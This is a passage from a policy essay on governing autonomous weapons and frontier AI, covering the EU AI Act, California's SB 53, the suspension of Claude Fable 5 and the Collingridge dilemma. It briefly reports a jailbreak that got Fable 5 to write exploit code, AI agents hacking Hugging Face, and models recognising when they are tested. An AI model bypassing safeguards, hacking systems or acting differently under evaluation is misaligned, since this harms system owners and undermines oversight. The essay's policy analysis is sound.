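Russia and the United States have an interest in avoiding new rules, but they also argue that the law of armed conflict already covers these weapons. For example, using a drone near a school is illegal today if it can't distinguish a tank from a school bus. New prohibitions might also rule out weapons that prove more precise than soldiers, and countries that ignore existing law would probably ignore a new protocol too. On this view, governments should explain how existing law applies and share good practice, as the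 United States proposed in September.

The main problem with relying on existing law is that governments interpret it differently. For example, the law requires a commander to take feasible precautions but doesn't specify how well the commander must be able to predict what an autonomous weapon will hit. The ICRC sets a very high standard. An army with a looser one could send an autonomous drone over a town for six hours and claim to have complied. Austria warned in September of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the UN human rights office also worries that armed groups and criminals will increasingly be able to get weapons that target people unless governments prohibit such weapons.

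The protocol banning blinding lasers is a useful precedent. Existing law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but lawyers disagreed about whether blinding a soldier was worse than killing him. The protocol ended that argument for the countries that accepted it. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could end similar legal arguments, although armies value these weapons much more than they valued blinding lasers.

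Governments that want such a ban could write it without the CCW, as they did with landmines. They would avoid the veto, and a treaty can change what is considered acceptable even among countries that don't sign it. But the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out, and South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September against splitting the issue between several forums. Members can also leave when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to withdraw from the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia.

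### How a car rule passed

Civilian regulators have agreed on an international rule for machines that act on their own. In June 2020 a UN forum on vehicles adopted a regulation on automated lane-keeping systems. These steer, brake and accelerate without the driver's help, whereas emergency systems just steer a drifting car back into its lane.

The first version allowed a car to drive itself at up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. At that speed the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, behind the one ahead. If it needs the driver to take over and the driver doesn't respond within ten seconds, it must begin a safe stop. Once regulators had more experience, they raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes, with effect from 2023.

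Narrowness helped, because engineers could give numbers for a single task on a single kind of road. But the voting rule was also very different from the CCW's. Under the agreement that governs these regulations, four fifths of the countries voting can adopt one, and a country that objects can decline to apply it. Under the CCW's consensus rule, everyone has to accept. If each of 128 governments had a 99% chance of accepting a text and decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it is

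0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28,

or a little over one in four. Governments don't decide independently, but a rule of this kind clearly gives great power to the least willing. About 100 of the CCW's 128 parties, or 78%, favoured binding rules in November, so a four-fifths vote would have been close.

Carmakers also needed a common standard to sell their systems abroad, and a country that adopted the regulation gave up no advantage over its rivals. An army that gives up a weapon, by contrast, may fear that its enemy will keep it. Changing the voting rule would make a weapons treaty easier to adopt, but Russia could still refuse to join.

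### When the weapon contains a general-purpose model

General-purpose models have made it harder to treat autonomous weapons as a narrow case. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. The two had a contract worth up to $200 million, and the military was using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved.

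In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He objected that current frontier models weren't reliable enough to control autonomous weapons, and offered to work with the department on improving this. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and said they might prove critical to national defence. The department said it had no plans to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations the military carried out.

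About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. American governments had previously used such measures against companies tied to foreign adversaries.

Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco provisionally blocked Trump's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. But the department had also relied on a second law, which Anthropic challenged in an appeals court in Washington. In April that court declined to suspend the designation under that law while it considered the case. This left Anthropic able to work for other agencies but shut out of the department's contracts.

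OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Under the agreement, the military may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but may not use them to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit depends on those existing rules, and as Horowitz has pointed out, American policy contains no general requirement to keep a human in the loop.

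Like the department, American diplomats in Geneva argued that existing law is enough. A government is right to be wary of letting a company set military policy, since voters can't remove Amodei. But Anthropic knew more than the department about how its model fails, and Congress had passed no law requiring anyone to act on that knowledge.

A contract also gives the company little power to enforce its limits. Claude might both summarise intelligence reports and rank possible targets, and on a classified network its developer may not be able to see which it is doing. A treaty that covered only finished autonomous weapons would have a similar difficulty. The army would have to show that it understood how the weapon behaves, but much of the evidence would belong to a company that built the model for other purposes and may never have tested it on a battlefield.

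## What governments have asked of general-purpose AI developers

Since 2023 the European Union, several American states and the White House have made demands of general-purpose AI developers. A legislature can pass a law governing an AI company without the company's consent, whereas Russia can block a protocol on autonomous weapons. In 2018 Bostrom could not name a clear, concrete action for governments to take on superintelligence. The newer laws cover models that already exist, so they don't prove him wrong, but they are good evidence of how far lawmakers have got with a similar problem.

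### How the AI Act got its chapter on models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, focused mainly on how AI is used. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as selecting job applicants or marking exams. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, though the same model might be used both to select applicants and to mark exams.

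Negotiators for the EU's national governments first proposed wording on general-purpose systems for the AI Act in November 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A year later, the governments agreed to apply some of the Act's high-risk requirements to these systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for developers of "foundation models", the term then in use. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and asked for codes of conduct instead. Under EU voting rules, they needed only one more country to block the law, which gave them a lot of leverage.

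In December 2023, negotiators of the EU's AI Act agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The duties began to apply in August 2025.

The EU's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They must also have a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks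 and loss of control. These developers must also report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

Words like "adequate" can be read in many ways. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, adds some detail. A developer that signs its safety chapter must write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. The developer also has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. These deadlines are as easy to check as the airport rule for drones.

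The code is far less specific on the central question of how much risk is acceptable. Each developer chooses and justifies its own criteria, and must not go ahead with a model that fails them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but must find another way to show that it does.

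### The first months of enforcement

For the first year, the Commission could not punish developers who ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and restrict access to a model. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates the models has 36 staff. That is a small team to check the work of the world's largest technology companies, though there are also few frontier developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on those few developers and not wait for a major incident.

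The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th. Some of the requests concerned safety, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office.

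This is the best evidence so far of developers ignoring the Act, and it concerns one of the Act's simplest duties, so even a clear duty may need enforcing. Some of the companies may have a defence, because developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. In an open letter to the European Council, three research and advocacy groups urged EU leaders to ensure that the EU AI Act is fully enforced, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market to follow the Commission's questions if necessary (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity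 to verify claims about computing power and test results.

The rules for high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 draft, still don't apply. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. If general-purpose AI were simply harder to regulate, we would expect the rules for particular uses to have taken effect first. One explanation is that the high-risk rules are more demanding. The developer of a frontier model can start by writing its own standards, but a company that sells hiring software will have to meet detailed requirements on accuracy and data quality, and it needs technical standards to know what those requirements mean in practice.

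### From SB 1047 to SB 53

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. It didn't require a model to pass any test. Congress had never made the reporting requirement law, so it ended when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

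In 2024, California's legislature tried to impose much stronger requirements through Senate Bill 1047, which would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

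Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system was used in a risky setting, and that it wasn't based on enough evidence about what AI systems can do. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts to help develop a better approach.

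A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and applies whatever the model is for. His first two objections apply to SB 53 about as well as to its predecessor, so they can't fully explain why he signed one and vetoed the other. The bills differ more in the duties they impose on developers.

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they threaten lives. The law protects employees who report dangers. It has no outside audit or shutdown requirement, and it does not ban the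 release of a dangerous model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for OpenAI.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the ban, which was the act's strictest part. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

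Illinois legislators passed the next state bill on frontier models, SB 315, shortly before June 2026. It brings back outside audits, which California had dropped. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" have become law.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

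The Trump administration took its most forceful action on general-purpose AI in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls, rather than any of these laws, to restrict two models that Anthropic had just released.

In May 2026 the Trump administration considered requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, and the president's economic adviser compared the idea to the approval of new drugs. But the executive order Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set out a voluntary scheme. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide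 which models qualified, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order explicitly rules out reading this part as authority for a mandatory licence.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

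Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received a government letter on 12 June ordering it to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

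The letter did not give details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had "jailbroken" Fable 5, or found a way around its safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

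Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the problem. But outsiders can't easily judge who was right, because the government had no published standard for how well a model must resist jailbreaks. Anthropic thinks no developer can prevent jailbreaks completely. It said that if the government treated every narrow jailbreak this way, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, does such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter, because the rules didn't require it. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the safeguards Fable 5 had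 at launch and the improved ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce's own experts thought highly of the safeguards on a model the department had restricted.

The legal basis was also doubtful. An export rule lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. But people who use Fable 5 receive answers to their questions, not the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this an export is "a considerable stretch". The department might reply that a foreign company could use millions of answers to train a copy. The essay questions this too, because the department has previously said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. It also notes that one provision cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from specific countries, whereas the letter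 covered all foreigners.

The Commerce Department let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work.

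The government could easily give Anthropic the concrete instruction to stop, and Anthropic complied at once. But the government hadn't decided in advance what would make the model acceptable, so the two sides had to work that out while customers waited. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases, as long as a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

The episode has also made it harder for companies to refuse to take part in the voluntary scheme. That same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order.

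### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all of this. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, from the conservative news site The Western Journal, quotes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI's agents had done this to Hugging Face two months earlier.

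The promise not to hack is clear enough that anyone could see when a company has broken it, but the others are harder to check. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as the company intended without assessing whether those aims were adequate. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

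### Congress after the elections

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already published a draft law with many of the same elements in June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large frontier developers would have to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months to check that they were following it. The auditors would have full access to a company's records, staff and systems, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would get $300 million over three years to oversee the system.

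In return, states would lose, for three years, the power to regulate how companies develop AI, though they could still regulate its use. Critics thought states would give up the power that matters most for safety. A revised version, the FRONTIER Act, overrides less state law. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

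Then Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

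The bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support it even if every Democrat did. If Trump vetoed it, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Wiblin, who favours much stricter rules, thinks that will be hard at the current level of concern. He expects more from narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports to Congress, and from attaching provisions to bills the president can't easily veto, like the annual defence bill. As of early December, no federal statute set general safety duties for frontier developers.

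### Who sets the standard

The same six duties recur across these laws and proposals, which differ in who decides what counts as meeting them. SB 315 is listed only for audits, the duty that sets it apart from its predecessors.

| Duty | In laws and bills that passed | In the vetoed SB 1047, the revoked 2023 order or the voluntary accord | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | EU AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act | SB 1047, 2023 order | The law lists the documents, and the developer writes the safety plan |
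| Test | EU AI Act; SB 53 and RAISE Act through the developer's plan | SB 1047, accord | Mostly the developer |
| Secure the model | EU AI Act; SB 53 and RAISE Act through the developer's plan | SB 1047 | Mostly the developer, within terms such as "adequate" |
| Report incidents | EU AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act | SB 1047 | The law in the American states; the law and the code of practice in the EU |
| Accept audit | EU AI Act (evaluation by the Commission), SB 315 | SB 1047, accord | Mostly the developer, when the auditor checks it against its own plan |
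| Stop | EU AI Act (by order of the Commission) | SB 1047 | A regulator or court, case by case |

Governments now have specific things to ask of developers, as most of this table shows. The duty to report an incident within 15 days is concrete, because a company either meets the deadline or misses it. There is also good reason to expect these reports to help, because other developers can check their own systems for the same weakness. Inspectors can verify that an auditor visited or that a training summary exists. Legislators had none of these provisions to copy in 2018, but in 2026 they could quickly assemble a respectable bill from them.

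The weakness is in the last column, because a law that tells a developer to write a safety plan and follow it is enforceable only as far as the plan is specific. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that raises novices' success at dangerous laboratory work by 20 percentage points, while another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If tests show that increase and both companies release their models anyway, the first has broken SB 53 and the second probably hasn't. This gives developers a legal reason to keep their plans vague.

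An early dispute in California was about what OpenAI meant by such wording in its own framework, rather than whether its model was safe to release. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied it and said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

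A company can also change its plan. In February, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. SB 53 did not prevent this, because it only requires a developer to publish a changed framework within 30 days and give its reasons. Customers and journalists can compare the versions, which offers some protection, but the law doesn't hold a company to the stronger one.

Politics is part of the reason some requirements did not become law. California's SB 1047 would have required annual audits and a shutdown switch, and a New York bill would have banned dangerous releases. Both states could have kept these provisions without discovering anything new, but California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and New York's governor had the ban removed in negotiations.

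But even the strict bills set no numerical limit on acceptable risk. SB 1047 would have forbidden "unreasonable" risk and let a court decide what that meant after something had gone wrong. The Commission can order a model off the market, but its code of practice lets developers propose how much risk is too much. No legislature has set an equivalent of the 0.3-metre line for frontier models, and it is hard to see how one could with today's tests, so Bostrom's complaint still holds on that narrower point.

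Rules that make companies write their own plans can work well when the regulator has an independent way to check the results. American meat plants have had to write and follow their own plans for controlling hazards since the late 1990s, but government inspectors also test the meat for salmonella. If a plant follows its plan and the meat is still contaminated, the inspectors know the plan is inadequate. California's officials can read OpenAI's framework and ask whether the company followed it, but they will learn whether the framework was good enough mostly from the incident reports.

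## Is it riskier to regulate too early or too late?

Incident reports reach officials only after some of the harm has happened. A stricter law might prevent that harm, but legislators would have to write it while they know less about what can go wrong.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know the effects are coming and can change the technology in time. Both conditions are rarely met at once. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

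*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later everyone knew about the pollution, but changing cars also meant changing everything that had grown up around them, such as refineries and suburbs.

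Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much. He recommended making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply, and he wanted societies to keep several technical options open. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that a system of many small units leaves more options open than one with a few very large units that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its huge data centres, is close to what Collingridge warned against.

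Croy's main objection is that flexibility costs money, and Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to pay for it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have budgeted for measuring it either. Croy thinks the solution is to recognise that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was new, but its effects were much easier to predict than those of the 1908 car. General-purpose AI is somewhere in between. Nobody can list everything a new model will do, but after the attack on Hugging Face, more break-ins are easy to predict.

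*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the dilemma: keeping rules flexible and trying to predict a technology's possible futures as early as possible. Collingridge preferred flexible rules, but if Croy is right, they don't work without some early prediction.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show which facts matter most. Suppose the right rule is worth 10 points to society and a wrong one does 6 points of harm. A legislature that acts now has a 50% chance of writing the right rule, and one that waits has an 80% chance. Waiting allows 2 points of harm in the meantime, and there is a 30% chance that by then it will be too late to act.

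Acting now is worth, on average,

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2.0,

and waiting is worth

0.7 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6) − 2 = 2.76.

Waiting is slightly better, but small changes in the assumptions can reverse that result. Acting now is better if the chance of losing the option to act is above about 41%, or if the chance of getting the rule right after waiting is below about 73%.

The example also assumes that if a legislature misses its chance, the only consequence is that it has no rule. If missing it also led to further harm worth more than about 2.5 points, acting now would again be better. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would estimate that harm to be vastly larger.

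Finally, suppose the legislature can repeal a wrong rule easily, so that a mistake loses 2 points instead of 6. Acting now is then worth 4.0 and waiting 3.32. This puts Collingridge's advice into numbers, although according to Croy, he thought that people dealing with a new technology don't know the probabilities and so can't maximise their expected gain. That is a good reason not to base a policy on the difference between 2.0 and 2.76. But a legislator deciding whether to wait still has to ask how damaging mistakes are, how much there is to learn, and whether the chance to act will last.

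### How costly are mistakes?

Some early rules do lasting damage. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so American companies sold weakened versions of their software abroad. Computers soon became fast enough to break the weak encryption, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the limits. But in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade encryption and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

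*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on global AI governance, also cites early internet regulation as a warning against overreach. It discusses the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who is sceptical of bans on particular AI techniques because many have both civilian and military uses, or don't correspond to an identifiable harm. He would base rules on capabilities instead, which should make them less likely to become obsolete when engineers change their methods.

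AI rules have varied in how easy they are to change. Negotiators could add a chapter on general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act because the law had not yet passed. After it passed, the EU needed another law to postpone the requirements for high-risk uses. In the United States, President Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement on his first day in office, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Claude Fable 5 after 18 days.

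American executive action on AI has therefore been cheap to undo, which in the example favours acting now. The trouble is that an incoming president can revoke a good rule as easily as a bad one. If politicians also scrapped two out of every five right rules, and a scrapped rule was worth nothing, acting now would be worth only

0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 2.0,

the same as when mistakes were expensive. After Biden's order ended, California and New York had to write reporting duties of their own.

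### What does waiting teach, and how long can it last?

Governments have learned from waiting. The 2026 proposals on autonomous weapons were much better than the earlier demand to keep a human in the loop, and legislators can now copy a duty to report incidents that didn't exist when Bostrom spoke to Ford. But knowledge of how to test models has not improved in the same way, because newer models more often recognise when they are being tested. A legislature that waits for a reliable safety test may wait a long time without reaching the 73% that the example requires. It has much less reason to delay requiring incident reports, since it already knows roughly what to ask for and could easily change a badly chosen deadline.

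Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models before the large trial of novices in biology had finished. Within about a month, Claude Mythos Preview went from never completing a simulated industrial attack to sometimes completing it.

Scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the failure of legal institutions to keep up with technology. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) observes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. Fast progress makes waiting to regulate more dangerous, but it also makes rules written today go out of date sooner. This is a reason to prefer early rules that don't depend on the details of current models, such as a duty to report when a model escapes from a test.

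*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the case for strong intervention may weaken over time, even as governments learn more. It gives the example of border closures in a pandemic, which work much better before the disease has spread, when officials have the least information. Some AI technologies could spread in a similar way.

The pandemic comparison fits some models better than others. A rule against publishing a model's weights comes too late once they are public. But a developer that keeps the weights and sells access can switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June. The 30% chance of losing the option is therefore probably far too low for models with published weights and too high for models whose weights are kept private, at least while the company is willing and able to obey an order to switch them off.

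### Coal and nuclear power

Governments regulated pollution from coal power late. Thomas Edison's first power station in New York was burning coal in 1882, but Congress didn't create strong national controls on air pollution until 1970. Even then, the toughest federal standards for power stations applied mainly to new ones. By then, cities depended on electricity from coal and many towns depended on the mines, the kind of entrenchment Collingridge described.

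The late rules still worked. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, cites estimates that respiratory illness caused by coal-fired electricity killed 23,600 Americans in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, a 44% fall that it attributes to tighter controls. But the delay also did harm, because about 10,000 more people died each year at the 2004 level than at the 2010 level.

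Coal was easier to regulate than published AI models are. According to the article, regulators often understand a new technology's risks because they come from familiar materials, such as the pollutants in smoke. Engineers could also fit filters to old power stations one at a time, and a station stops polluting when it closes.

Nuclear power, by contrast, was regulated early. Congress put nuclear technology under federal control in 1946, eleven years before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened. The UCLA article counts civilian nuclear power as a success of risk management. It reports that the projected number of radiation deaths from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident is zero. For Fukushima in 2011, the number also rounds to zero, although the evacuation led to about 50 deaths among ill and elderly people.

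Chernobyl was far worse. It killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, and the article puts projected cancer deaths at about 4,000. The Soviet state had also controlled its reactors from the beginning, so early control is not enough if the design is dangerous and the operators are badly trained.

The comparison with coal is also an argument against strict early rules. Three accidents as bad as Chernobyl every year would kill about 12,000 people, fewer than American coal power killed in 2010. If safety rules made nuclear power so expensive that electricity companies burned more coal, the rules contributed to some of the deaths from coal. Economists disagree about how much of the expense came from regulation rather than from other causes, such as poor project management. Legislatures can easily overlook this kind of harm because nobody investigates a coal death as a failure of nuclear regulation.

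Frontier AI shares some of the features that made nuclear power manageable. The article credits layers of backup safety systems, a small number of facilities run by technically competent organisations, and wide agreement that the risks needed control. Frontier AI also has few developers, but there is much less agreement that its risks need control. The article also finds that governments have managed the risks of scientific research relatively well, which is encouraging for containment rules that apply while a model is still in the laboratory. But it lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, a description that closely fits general-purpose AI after release. This is a further reason to concentrate early rules on the period before release.

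### Did political attention start an arms race?

Acting early could also be dangerous. In 2018, Bostrom worried that premature political attention to superintelligence might feed an arms race. We can now compare that worry with what politicians and companies did, and in what order.

Companies were already competing over AI. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they worried about Google's lead. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google announced its own chatbot within three months. Governments were also competing without being prompted by warnings about superintelligence. China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China a month before ChatGPT came out.

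Warnings about human extinction reached a wide political audience in 2023, through open letters and a summit in Britain. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. A year later, Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy combines government supercomputers and scientific data to use AI to speed up research. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission's goal is scientific discovery, rather than the artificial general intelligence that the commission wanted to pursue.

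In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" On 30 September the defence secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, the Epoch Times article *Bessent* reports (Frudd, 2026). In November Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence.

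This order of events rules out the simplest version of Bostrom's fear, since political alarm about superintelligence can't have started a race that companies and governments had already joined. The alarm may still have made the race worse. The commission called for its Manhattan Project the year after the warnings spread, as Bostrom would have predicted. But ChatGPT could have caused both the warnings and the commission's call, by convincing some people that advanced AI was dangerous and others that the race was worth winning. The United States and China also had many other reasons to compete. Nobody can observe what the two countries would have done without the warnings, so the order of events alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

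The reasons officials give are some evidence of what motivates them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that Chinese models were dangerous because people used them in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. This is a typical argument for an arms race, but he based it on hacking by a rival rather than on anything safety campaigners had said. However, officials don't always give their real reasons, and campaigners who call superintelligence the most powerful technology in history may have helped persuade them that it was worth having.

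Bostrom's worry also applies more to some kinds of attention than to others. A requirement to report safety incidents gives a rival hardly any reason to hurry, unlike a state-funded project to reach superintelligence first.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have talked despite the race. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In September, Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this their first dialogue on AI, although officials had met in Geneva in 2024, under Biden.

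*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping approved the alert system at the White House later that week, and that the White House said a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. So Trump agreed to modest international cooperation on AI in the same week that he publicly rejected international control of it.

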